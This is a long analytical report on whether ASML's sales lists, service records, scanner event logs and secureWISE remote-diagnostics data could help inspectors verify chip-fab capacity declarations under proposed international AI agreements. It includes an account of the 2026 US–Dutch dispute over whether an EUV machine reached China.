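# What ASML's Service and Remote Diagnostics Reveal About How Lithography Machines Are Used

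## Scanners, fabs and the declaration to be checked

ASML, based in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also leads two Japanese firms, Nikon and Canon, in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML continues to maintain and monitor its machines after it sells them, and that work produces records of where each machine is, how it has been running and which parts it has used up.

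Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements on AI under which governments would limit, or at least count, the production of AI chips. A chipmaker would have to declare what its factories contain and what they make, and an international inspectorate would have to verify the declaration. ASML would be a third party with its own commercial reasons to know how its machines are performing. How much its records could confirm depends first on what a lithography machine does and how a factory uses it.

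### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive film, the photoresist, over the wafer, which then goes to the lithography machine, or scanner. The scanner holds a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, in most scanners at four times its final size. Optics shrink the pattern and project it onto a rectangle of the wafer called the field, at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The mask and wafer move in step under a narrow band of light, so the image sweeps across the field (hence "scanner"). The wafer then shifts and the machine prints the next field, until roughly a hundred fields cover the wafer. Other machines develop the resist and etch the pattern into the material underneath, or deposit metal where the resist has left an opening. The wafer then gets a fresh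 coat of resist and goes back for its next layer.

The wafer goes back to the scanner dozens of times because a chip is built in layers. The transistors at the bottom need several patterns. Above them are the levels of wiring, ten or more on an advanced processor, and each level needs at least one pattern for the wires and another for the vertical connections to the level below. Every pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres.

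The types of scanner differ in how fine a line they can print. Engineers estimate the limit with a simple rule:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ reflects the quality of the printing process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. DUV scanners use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. The most capable, immersion DUV scanners, use 193-nanometre light and keep water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV scanner uses 13.5-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres. Chip factories, or fabs, work somewhat above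 both limits.

The short wavelength of EUV light complicates the machine. Air and glass absorb the light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second.

A fab without EUV can still print features below the immersion limit by multipatterning, which builds one fine layer out of several coarser exposures. In the simplest version, the fab splits the lines of a layer between two masks, prints and etches every other line, then prints and etches the rest in the gaps. Another version prints one set of lines, grows a thin film on both sides of each and strips away the original, leaving two lines for every one printed. Further exposures then trim the pattern. Both methods take extra time and add chances of misalignment. They also make chips harder to count, because a fab with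 no EUV scanner may still be making advanced chips, and two fabs with equally busy scanners may produce quite different numbers of wafers.

### Exposure passes, wafer starts and idle hours

An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through a scanner. The usual measure of a fab's size is its wafer starts, the number of new wafers it begins processing in a month. Availability is the share of time a scanner is fit to run, and utilisation is the share of time it is processing production wafers.

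Suppose a fab has only one scanner, though real fabs have more. It starts 1,000 wafers in a 30-day month, and each wafer needs 50 exposure passes, which makes 50,000 passes. At 100 wafers an hour, the scanner needs 500 hours. Maintenance takes up 72 of the month's 720 hours, so availability is 648 ÷ 720, or 90 per cent. Utilisation is 500 ÷ 720, or 69 per cent. In the remaining 148 available hours, the scanner prints nothing for sale because it is waiting for wafers or engineers are running tests on it.

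An inspector would care a good deal about those 148 hours, because they are enough for 14,800 more passes, or 296 more wafers, nearly 30 per cent on top of the 1,000. A chipmaker might report its fab's capacity truthfully but its actual output falsely. Estimating chip output from a real fab's machine hours also requires other figures, including how many chips fit on a wafer and how many of those work.

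### Why an AI agreement might count chips at the fab

Training and running the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than twenty facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. There are tens of thousands of data centres, though probably only a small fraction house AI chips. They conclude that governments would do better to track chips from the fab onwards than to search for secret data centres later.

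Later work on detection supports them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how small a hidden data centre could be before the available methods missed it. Satellites can usually identify a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling plant is too large for an ordinary building of that size. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can probably be traced too, but that could still leave about a million unaccounted for. The best argument for starting at the factory seems to be that if inspectors caught every new chip as it left the fab, they would only need to search for hidden ones at the start of the agreement.

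Some proposals go beyond counting and would limit production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty whose governing council could cap the yearly output of AI chips. The cap is meant to stop a country from building up spare production capacity, leaving the treaty and racing ahead before others could respond. The treaty would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips for the related reason that a fab can keep producing chips for many years, while each chip is useful for only a few.

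*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers stopping the production of new AI chips. It cites forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so much of the hardware for dangerous systems may not exist yet. A complete stop would also be easier to verify than a limit on production. Satellite pictures and electricity readings can show that a fab has shut down, but they are much less useful for showing that a working fab has made 1,000 wafers rather than 1,296. Checking a working fab's output calls for a detailed declaration.

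Counting chips may not be enough. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by about a factor of three a year, which is why their treaty also restricts research. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to remain infeasible for some years, but to become more feasible as a violation requires fewer and lower-quality chips.

ASML's records exist, but their use by an inspectorate is hypothetical. There is no inspectorate for AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for their treaty either.

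### What the proposals ask of fabs and machines

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the fullest and oldest account of how a chipmaker might cheat. It starts from nuclear safeguards, under which states declare their nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts. Under Baker's hypothetical agreement, states would report the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of advanced AI chips "and of the machines that make them". A state that wanted to make secret chips could understate what its declared machines produce, run undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or build a secret fab.

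Baker's scheme would detect understated output by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking the fab's purchases of materials and monitoring what leaves the site. To find undeclared machines, inspectors would search the fab and check the building against its plans for hidden rooms. To find secret fabs, they would use satellites, the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site. Baker offers the scheme as proof that such checks could work, and explicitly not as a recommendation.

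The instruments matter most here. Baker judges that a package of measures including them could detect an attempted violation at least nine times in ten, but no one has tried the package in a fab. A scanner already records a great deal about its own operation, so fabs may already have something like Baker's instrument, built by ASML for other purposes.

For years the IAEA's nuclear safeguards system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker found that its investigations of secret facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely with tips from national intelligence agencies. An inspectorate that visited only declared fabs could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

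The later proposals add less detail than one might expect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors identify the lithography machines in a fab to learn what kinds of chips it can make, and use the number of machines or the floor area to set an upper bound on output. The bound is useful, but loose if the inspectors do not know how many passes each wafer needs. The presence of advanced machines indicates that a fab can make advanced chips, but their absence does not rule this out, because older machines can make some advanced chips through multipatterning. Wasil and colleagues foresee the obvious evasion, which is to conceal manufacturing capability.

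Scher and Thiergart come closest to proposing a way to check declared capacity. Their inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that fabs "have the manufacturing capacity claimed". They think governments could set this up in less than a year, and could set up tracking of raw materials and equipment, including EUV machines, in one to three years. Both estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They leave it to future research to work out how chip production would be tracked.

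*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes registering both chip production and the machines used for it. Fabs would register with an international body and report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare these reports with the fabs' output logs, customs papers and purchases by large computer operators. A second register would track critical equipment. EUV scanners head its first tier, which also includes key optics and laser systems for lithography machines but not immersion DUV scanners. The list is open to additions, and immersion DUV scanners look like a necessary one, because a fab could otherwise use them with multipatterning to make advanced chips without having any scanner on the register.

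Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts AI chips under monitoring from fabrication onwards and halts production at any facility where monitoring is not feasible. Any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between member states, needs the consensus of the governing council. Because the article is meant to be legally binding, it is precise about permissions, but it leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex that has not been written.

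Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind. By their count, six include some tracking of chip production, three include inspections of fabs, and two include both export controls on fab equipment and production caps. The count of inspections is slightly low, since Al Ramiah and colleagues also call for on-site visits to fabs, but most of the effort has still gone into chips already in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, describes six layers of verification. Some are built into AI chips or attached around them, and others depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The aims include ruling out hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips.

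This literature treats the machine maker almost entirely as a seller. Baker would monitor suppliers' sales and perhaps put cameras at the most centralised suppliers. Al Ramiah and colleagues want transfer records and audits of suppliers, and Scher and colleagues want approval before equipment changes hands. Koopmanschap and Barten remark that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs, but they don't develop the point. These measures cover a scanner only until it reaches the customer, which leaves out most of the life of a machine that can run for decades. None of the proposals sets out how an inspectorate might use what ASML learns afterwards from service visits, spare-parts shipments and telemetry (the operating data that a machine records and may send to its maker).

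### A declaration in five lines

Parts of the proposals can be combined into a five-line capacity declaration, though no proposal contains a finished form for a chipmaker to fill in.

| Line | What the chipmaker states | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Site | The fab's address, buildings and production areas | Registration of fabs in Al Ramiah and colleagues; checks of building plans in Baker |
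| 2. Machines | Every scanner, with its type, serial number and position | Reporting of chipmaking machines in Baker |
| 3. Installed capacity | The most wafers the fab could start in a month with those machines | Claimed capacity in Scher and Thiergart; upper bounds in Wasil and colleagues |
| 4. Actual wafer starts | The wafers the fab did start, month by month | Production volumes in Al Ramiah and colleagues |
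| 5. Products | The chip designs made and the wafers given to each | Technical specifications in Al Ramiah and colleagues; authorised designs in Barnett and colleagues |

The form differs from its sources in two ways. The sources mostly call for a count of finished chips, but lines 3 and 4 count wafers because wafers are what pass through a scanner. A real declaration would also list etching, deposition and inspection machines, but line 2 lists only scanners because ASML's records could provide little information about the other machines.

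For the imaginary fab with one scanner, line 3 would be 1,296 and line 4 would be 1,000. Line 3 is less reliable because it depends on assumptions about how many passes each wafer needs and how much of the month the machine is fit to run. A chipmaker that wanted to look small could choose both assumptions to lower the figure. Each of Baker's three ways of cheating affects a different line: a secret fab is missing from line 1, an undeclared machine is missing from line 2, and understated output makes line 4 false.

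Each kind of evidence that ASML's work produces has to be checked against three questions: where a scanner is, how heavily it runs, and what it makes. Location bears on lines 1 and 2, where an inspectorate also has the harder task of satisfying itself that no scanner is running somewhere else. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, so its sales list ought to cover all of them. Its list does not cover all DUV machines, because other companies make them too. How heavily a scanner runs bears on lines 3 and 4. A delivery record can establish where a machine went, but not whether anyone ever switched it on.

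Line 5, which covers what a scanner makes, is likely to be the hardest to establish from the machine. The same processes produce both AI chips and smartphone chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the finished products are easy to tell apart, partly because an AI processor comes with a large amount of high-speed memory. But manufacturers add that memory during packaging, long after the wafer has left the scanner. During exposure, the chips differ in the pattern on the mask, which stays with the chipmaker.

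## Location records: the 2026 dispute over whether an EUV machine is in China

Of the three questions, ASML should find it easiest to answer where a scanner is, at least for EUV machines, which are few, very large and sold only by ASML. In 2026 the company had to answer that question for a government that doubted its word. The dispute is probably the closest anyone has come to testing ASML's location records as evidence.

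### The allegation and the replies

In private meetings that began in April 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's senior executives he was concerned that an EUV machine had reached China, according to Asia Times. Export controls prevent ASML from selling any there. Bloomberg reported the meetings on 19 June. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports a stronger claim, that Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed a machine could be operating there.

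By then ASML was already circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". In it the company counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, and listed none of the 340 in China. The company also said that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines, and that customers could not move a machine without ASML because of the specialised handling it needs.

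ASML went further in public, telling Shah, Dey and Peverieri that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

Senior US officials, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, said they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components to China, along with equipment for transporting EUV machines. They would not share the evidence because they considered it too sensitive. Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, adds that they had apparently not shown it to ASML either. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof of a whole machine in China. The officials therefore described evidence of parts and transport equipment, while Lutnick's concern and most of ASML's paper were about a complete machine.

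The Dutch government enforces the export rules that ASML allegedly broke. On the day of the Bloomberg story, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters that Dutch controls were "ontzettend robuust" (incredibly robust), according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). He declined to discuss individual cases but said that the state would act at once on any breach and was taking no action at that point. In late June he went to Washington to make the same case to Lutnick and members of Congress. His civil servants seem to have doubted the story. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, described the Bloomberg article as sharing "geruchten" (rumours).

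Sjoerdsma (2026) formally answered parliament on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. He repeated that the authorities were taking no enforcement action. He declined to say publicly whether the Americans had shared any information. He agreed with Hoogeveen that unproven allegations and foreign pressure must not steer Dutch export controls.

None of this shows that the Dutch government has confirmed ASML's list. Sjoerdsma told The Economist on 2 July that his government was not investigating the claim (*Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*). He did not say that anyone had inspected the machines.

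The dispute then faded without being resolved. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) noted in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that there was still no public evidence for the accusation at the end of July. By late November the two governments were instead arguing over the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press allies to adopt American export controls on chipmaking equipment. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the bill's backers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill in December, and that Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

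### How an EUV machine travels

An EUV scanner is about the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes. Gilli and colleagues count more than 100,000 components at the system level, or roughly 700,000 including the parts inside each subsystem, from about 5,000 suppliers. ASML assembles and tests the machine, takes it apart and ships it on several planes. Its engineers then rebuild it in the customer's cleanroom.

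A thief would have to reverse all of these steps and then repeat them at another site. Production on the machine would have to stop, and a crew would have to break its vacuum, remove the modules and pack them without contaminating the mirrors. They would do this in front of ASML's staff, because the company keeps roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers inside its customers' fabs, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. The owner would notice too, since a standard EUV scanner costs around $180 million and the newest type about $380 million. It is hard to see how a working machine could leave a fab unless the customer or ASML helped to hide its removal.

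That is a good argument against quiet theft but a weaker one against collusion. When ASML says that customers "cannot" relocate a machine, it means that they lack the equipment and the skill, which someone else might acquire. Nothing in the reports of its paper suggests a physical lock. A number of former ASML engineers now work in China, and the officials said that their evidence included equipment for transporting EUV machines. If they were right, that would weaken ASML's claim about handling, because a customer would need such equipment to move a scanner alone. The claim stands if the equipment had some other use or never existed, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the evidence.

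A scanner's connection to ASML also has limits as proof of location. If the connection were lost, ASML would know when and at which site something had happened, but not where the scanner had gone. Connections can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a network fault or a long repair, so a lost connection is only useful as a warning if somebody follows it up. For EUV machines somebody usually can, because an ASML engineer is likely to be in the building.

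A smuggled scanner would also be hard to run. It needs constant calibration, and ASML supplies the spare parts, software updates and hands-on servicing. A support engineer trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised. In one case that Gilli and colleagues recount, an engineer felt a slight warp in a cooling hose that would have halted the machine if it had burst. The materials and equipment used with the scanner are nearly as scarce. A small group of companies, most of them Japanese, makes most of the photoresist good enough for volume production with EUV. Tokyo Electron sells essentially all the machines that coat and develop it, and two or three firms make the blank masks.

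This is limited comfort for Washington, which was presumably worried that Chinese engineers would study the machine and copy it. Gilli and colleagues doubt that the engineers would get very far. They think access to a machine could speed up work on particular components, but that much of what makes the whole system run is unwritten experience spread among thousands of people at ASML and its suppliers. An inspectorate counting chips would worry less than Washington about one stolen scanner, since a machine without parts or service would add little to a country's output. Purchases of EUV resist or mask blanks by a fab with no declared EUV scanner would also be a warning sign, one that doesn't depend on ASML's records.

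### The machine that SMIC bought

One EUV machine came close to going to China legally. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, ordered it, and the Dutch authorities granted a licence for the sale in 2018. Evertiq, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in the first Trump administration, then lobbied the Dutch government against the sale, and that American officials shared an intelligence report with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, when he visited Washington in July 2019.

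American officials had to persuade the Dutch to block the sale because they could not forbid it themselves. American rules allowed Washington to require a licence for a foreign product if at least 25 per cent of it was American components, and a Commerce Department audit found that the machine was below that threshold. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that the Dutch would have approved the sale without American pressure.

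ASML said in 2019 that it could not ship EUV machines to China while the Dutch government was considering the application to renew its licence, according to South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*. SMIC said the delivery was still at the "paperwork" stage. The licence was never renewed. Seven years later, the machine is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped to China*.

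The case is a success for export control, but it also exposes a gap in ASML's count. ASML sorted its machines into operating and decommissioned. A machine that a customer bought but never received does not obviously belong in either group, nor does one in crates at an airport. The Economist took the 340 to be every EUV machine that ASML has produced. If so, the count must include the SMIC machine, perhaps because ASML put it to another use. An inspectorate would want a separate entry for machines that have left the factory but not yet started up. A machine would be easier to divert during that period than at any later point, because it is not connected to ASML, is already in pieces, and is supposed to be on the move.

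### Retired machines and loose parts

The 26 decommissioned machines are a harder case than the 314 working ones. In May, before the story broke, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, discussed them in a TechCrunch interview that AIChief reproduced. He said every machine ASML had shipped either was in use with a customer and tracked, or had "been dismantled and came back to us".

A dismantled machine sends no data, so ASML's ability to notice a lost connection doesn't help here. An inspector visiting a working scanner can read its serial number and watch it print. With a retired one, the inspector would have to judge from stored modules and paperwork whether the original machine is all accounted for. Some parts may have been used as spares in other scanners and others scrapped, which would not be suspicious. But the record of a retired machine is only as good as the record of its parts,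 and ASML has published nothing about how it accounts for them.

The same difficulty applies to new parts. ASML told American officials that its own engineers handle the components it ships, inside customers' fabs, but it can't say the same of everything its suppliers make. Many industry experts told The Economist that the shipment of a whole machine was highly unlikely, while some believed that related components could have reached China, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. A list of 340 complete machines can't confirm or rule out such shipments of components.

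ASML's denial is also open to interpretation, because it covers parts "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". On a strict reading, that excludes components that fit both DUV and EUV scanners, and ASML legally sells DUV scanners and their parts to China. It may also exclude a frame for carrying an EUV machine, since the frame isn't used in the machine. Gore-Langton reports that ASML denies exporting EUV-related equipment, which is broader. Still, the officials could have seen real shipping records for real equipment even if ASML's statement was literally true.

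### Whom to believe

The officials had grounds for suspicion besides the evidence they withheld. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year, but that it had not yet made a working chip. A US court had ruled in 2018 that a competitor set up by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets. Fouquet argued in May that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine without first having one, and concluded that reports of Chinese copying must be wrong. But anyone who accepts his premise and also believes the reports from Shenzhen might conclude that the engineers had a machine, or at least large parts of one.

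The details from Shenzhen point the other way. The prototype takes up much of a factory floor, far more space than an ASML scanner, which suggests that its team worked from memory and from parts of other equipment. According to the reports that Gilli and colleagues cite, the engineers took apart older machines and studied their components.

ASML's sales of parts to China had already drawn criticism in December 2025, when two Dutch news programmes, NOS and Nieuwsuur, reported that one of the buyers was a subsidiary of CETC, a defence group owned by the Chinese state. The China specialist van der Lugt (2025), in *ASML deserved better*, called the report reckless because the journalists had not established which parts these were or which systems they were for. ASML (2025) replied that it strictly follows the law and applies for licences where it needs them. It added that a supplier cannot judge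 which Chinese chipmakers export controls should cover, and that national security is a matter for governments. That is a fair position for a company to take, but it would not reassure an American official who already thinks the Dutch rules are too loose.

The officials' evidence can still have value even though it is secret. Intelligence agencies rarely want to reveal how they know something, and their tips mattered a great deal in Baker's nuclear cases. People who had heard the American case told The Economist it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

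But American officials had aired suspicions about EUV machines in China before, also without producing evidence. They also had other interests involving ASML. The MATCH Act had been before Congress since April, and a scandal about smuggled scanners would help its supporters. Loizos points out that Lutnick's department had agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a company developing a new light source for EUV machines. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times suggests that American analysts made an innocent mistake, reading DUV equipment or stray parts in customs records as a complete EUV system. An intelligence report about the Shenzhen prototype might have caused the same confusion.

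ASML expected about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from permitted sales to China, and it could have lost that business and its export licences elsewhere over one illegal sale. Fouquet also described a firewall that keeps the company's staff in China away from EUV technology, documents and training. These are good reasons to think that ASML's management did not sell a machine to China, but they are weaker evidence of what a supplier, a customer or a single employee might have done.

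On the public record, ASML has the better case on whether a complete scanner is in China. The accusation about components is unresolved because nobody outside the US government knows which components the officials meant.

### Proving a negative

Bloomberg described ASML as having to prove a negative, a phrase Gore-Langton repeats. How hard that is depends on which claim the company has to disprove.

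The easiest claim to check would be that no machine on ASML's list is in China, because inspectors could visit every entry. If only one of the 340 machines were missing, they would have to visit nearly all of them to be confident of finding the gap. A random sample of 50 would have a 15 per cent chance of including the missing machine, and a 90 per cent chance would take 306 visits. If ten were missing, about 70 visits would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. Visiting every entry would be easier than the total suggests, since a handful of chipmakers own most EUV scanners and keep many of them in the same buildings. There is no public sign that either government tried it.

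ASML's own records can't show whether it built a machine and left it off the list, but its suppliers' records might. Every EUV scanner needs a set of mirrors from the German optics firm Zeiss and a laser from Trumpf, also a German company. If Zeiss had delivered complete sets for 345 machines and ASML listed 340, ASML would have to account for the other five sets, which might be spares or parts of scanners still being assembled. Investigators would have to trust Zeiss, or assume that the two companies would not risk giving the same false figures.

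ASML cannot show that China has no EUV machine of any kind. Its paper was about "any ASML EUV System", so the Shenzhen prototype would not appear on the company's list, however accurate the list was. Most experts consulted by The Economist think a fully functional Chinese machine could be a decade away, although the Chinese government wants working chips by 2028. Once there are many such machines, ASML's list will no longer cover all the world's EUV scanners. Finding the rest would depend on satellites, intelligence agencies and the suppliers of resist and masks.

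The paper did not settle the matter in Washington, though its weaknesses were probably not the main reason. Everything in it came from ASML: the count, the connection data and the claim about handling. The officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, and a company acting in bad faith would have circulated the same document. Lutnick could have won the argument with one serial number or one photograph from a Chinese fab, but ASML could not rebut the claim of a shipment without knowing its date or contents, which the officials would not supply.

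A capacity declaration would put ASML in a more comfortable position, because the chipmaker would be under suspicion. If a chipmaker declared 20 EUV scanners on line 2 and ASML's records showed 22 at the same address, inspectors would have two serial numbers to ask about and a building to search. ASML would have no obvious reason to invent scanners, although it might hesitate to expose a good customer.

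## Machine data and remote diagnostics

Inspectors who found all 22 scanners would still not know how much work each one did, because output can fall far below capacity. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the total number of wafers exposed by ASML's EUV fleet rose from 59 million to 111 million during 2022, while the number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is roughly 900 exposure passes per machine per day. The busiest machine averaged more than 2,900 a day over one week in June. Engineers were still setting up some of the newer machines, which lowers the average. Even so, an inspectorate that assumed every machine ran at the busiest machine's pace would have overestimated the fleet's output about threefold.

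To do better, inspectors would need each machine's own record. ASML evidently receives similar data, since the same slides show the highest daily count on any single EUV machine for each week from 2018. They also show that 51 machines each exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2022, up from 15 in 2021.

### What a scanner records

A modern ASML scanner works on two wafers at once, measuring one while it exposes the other. On the measuring side, sensors find the wafer's position and map the height of its surface, which varies by a few hundred nanometres to several microns. *Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure* (Berghuis, 2017), a master's thesis written at ASML, describes how the scanner then divides the height map into the fields it will print and works out how to raise and tilt the wafer to keep each field in focus. According to the thesis, the scanner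 logs measurements throughout. If a value falls outside its limits, the scanner may repeat the measurement, reject the wafer or its whole lot (the batch it travels in), or stop.

According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, more than 100,000 sensors and moving parts supply data. Each machine also keeps an event log, a running list of what it did and what went wrong. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (2022) reports that a lithography machine can have thousands of distinct types of event and log millions of entries in a fairly short working time.

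The light source's pulses are also counted. DUV scanners use pulsed lasers, and SEMI, the trade association that writes the industry's equipment standards, has added pulse counts to the measures it defines for them. The latest EUV sources fire 60,000 times a second. The scanner also controls the dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. A higher dose takes longer to deliver, so a wafer count is more informative alongside the dose. For example, ASML specifies 160 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules per square centimetre for one EUV model.

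A scanner must identify each wafer and the mask to use with it. An ASML patent covers identifying a wafer by a mark on it, or by its lot code and place in the lot, and storing a history of how the machine processed it. *Method of operating a lithographic apparatus* (Luehrmann, Schmitt-Weaver and colleagues) describes a scanner that measures each mask as it is loaded, to align it and check for contamination. Patents show what a scanner can do, but a given fab may not use every feature.

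The fab's production software selects the recipe, the file of settings for one layer, that the scanner runs. The scanner sends a message back when it starts and finishes each lot. Messages between the two usually follow SECS/GEM, a family of SEMI standards for communication between machines and a factory's computers. They travel on the fab's own network and do not need to leave the building.

### How data leave the fab

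In 1999, ASML began looking for a way to connect to its machines remotely, and it introduced one to customers in 2005 or 2006, according to SEMI's *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a short biography of the specialist who worked on it. ASML still uses the system, secureWISE. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, a set of slides by ASML systems engineer Gerhardt (2025), gives the fullest account of what the company does with it. Gerhardt writes that the link supports all of ASML's equipment.

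The link is permanent, and much of the traffic is automated. ASML's computers can fetch files from the machines on a schedule, and software monitors performance. Gerhardt says lithography equipment needs monitoring around the clock, and by his figures, machine data have roughly tripled in ten years.

PDF Solutions, an American company that sells software to chipmakers, owns secureWISE and runs the private network behind it. An appliance inside each fab connects the machines to that network. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the fab's administrators use the appliance to control who can reach each machine and to audit what those people did. So although ASML can schedule a download every night, the fab can refuse it.

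An ASML engineer can also open a session to view a machine's screen remotely, but needs the fab operator's approval to take control of the screen. Another function sends authorised commands to the machine. According to *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* (Abegglen, 2025), the system can record and replay sessions, so the fab can check what a remote user did.

If a fab does not allow a connection, people carry the files out on USB drives or email them. Abegglen, whose company sells a remote link, considers both methods riskier than that link. For an inspectorate, the main drawback is that a person selects the files. A scheduled download would at least show a gap if one night's file were missing.

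A newer route is a headset with a camera, worn by an engineer in the fab, which lets specialists elsewhere see what the engineer sees and talk them through the job. Electronics360's *Using augmented reality to install and support semiconductor equipment* (2020) reports that ASML had extended the method to more than 60 customers by July 2020. Chipmakers had been reluctant to let cameras into their fabs until the pandemic kept ASML's specialists at home, and GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, was the first to agree. The customer has full control over this route because it can refuse the camera. The video is good evidence that a machine exists and of its condition that day, but it provides little evidence about the week before.

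Chipmakers put up with this because stoppages are expensive. ASML's customer support director, quoted in Microsoft's *ASML redefining customer support with mixed reality technology*, says losing one machine for a day could cost a chipmaker millions.

Customers differ in how they handle remote access. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* says that nearly all production fabs using 300-millimetre wafers are connected. But Abegglen complains that many in the industry still believe remote access is impossible, or possible only for "a few privileged OEMs" (equipment makers). Both can be true if fabs connect only some of their suppliers, and ASML would be an obvious choice. Intel was still rolling the link out across its sites in December 2025.

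It is harder to tell whether EUV and DUV machines differ. Gerhardt's slides do not distinguish between them or break down access by customer. Age may matter more than the type of light. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary*, a record for a used DUV scanner, contains test results dated from 2005 to 2012 but "no recent data" on how many wafers an hour the scanner could process. An inspector may find little data on an old machine like this.

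### What has reached ASML

Several student projects at ASML describe the company's log collection in more detail than its marketing does. Verploegen's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML* says the company collects event logs from thousands of machines in the field and diagnoses failures in near real time. Its diagnostic software compares each failure's symptoms with a set of rules and with earlier failures, and can often recommend a repair.

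Berghuis worked with error records from November 2015 to October 2016 for three models of immersion DUV scanner at customers' sites. An ASML database held each error and the downtime it caused, and Berghuis could match these to each machine's configuration, including its location and sensors. ASML was therefore keeping histories of individual DUV scanners ten years ago, at least of their faults.

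ASML studies how busy machines are as well as why they break. Its customer support page mentions monitoring software that can find "potential productivity deficiencies in the customer fab". Sangitrao looked for patterns in scanner logs that might explain slow throughput. For years ASML has also celebrated DUV scanners that expose a million wafers in 365 days. Silicon Semiconductor's *TWINSCAN passes 4000 wph* counted more than 200 machines in this "million wafer club", including over 25 immersion machines. The club is a joint venture with customers, who might have volunteered the figures. It is therefore weaker evidence of automatic reporting than the weekly EUV counts.

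The newest EUV scanners, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55, are the most closely watched. In September 2026 an ASML manager said that the fleet had been available 84 per cent of the time in July (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). Ten of these machines were running at four customers, and scanners of this type had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers by mid-July.

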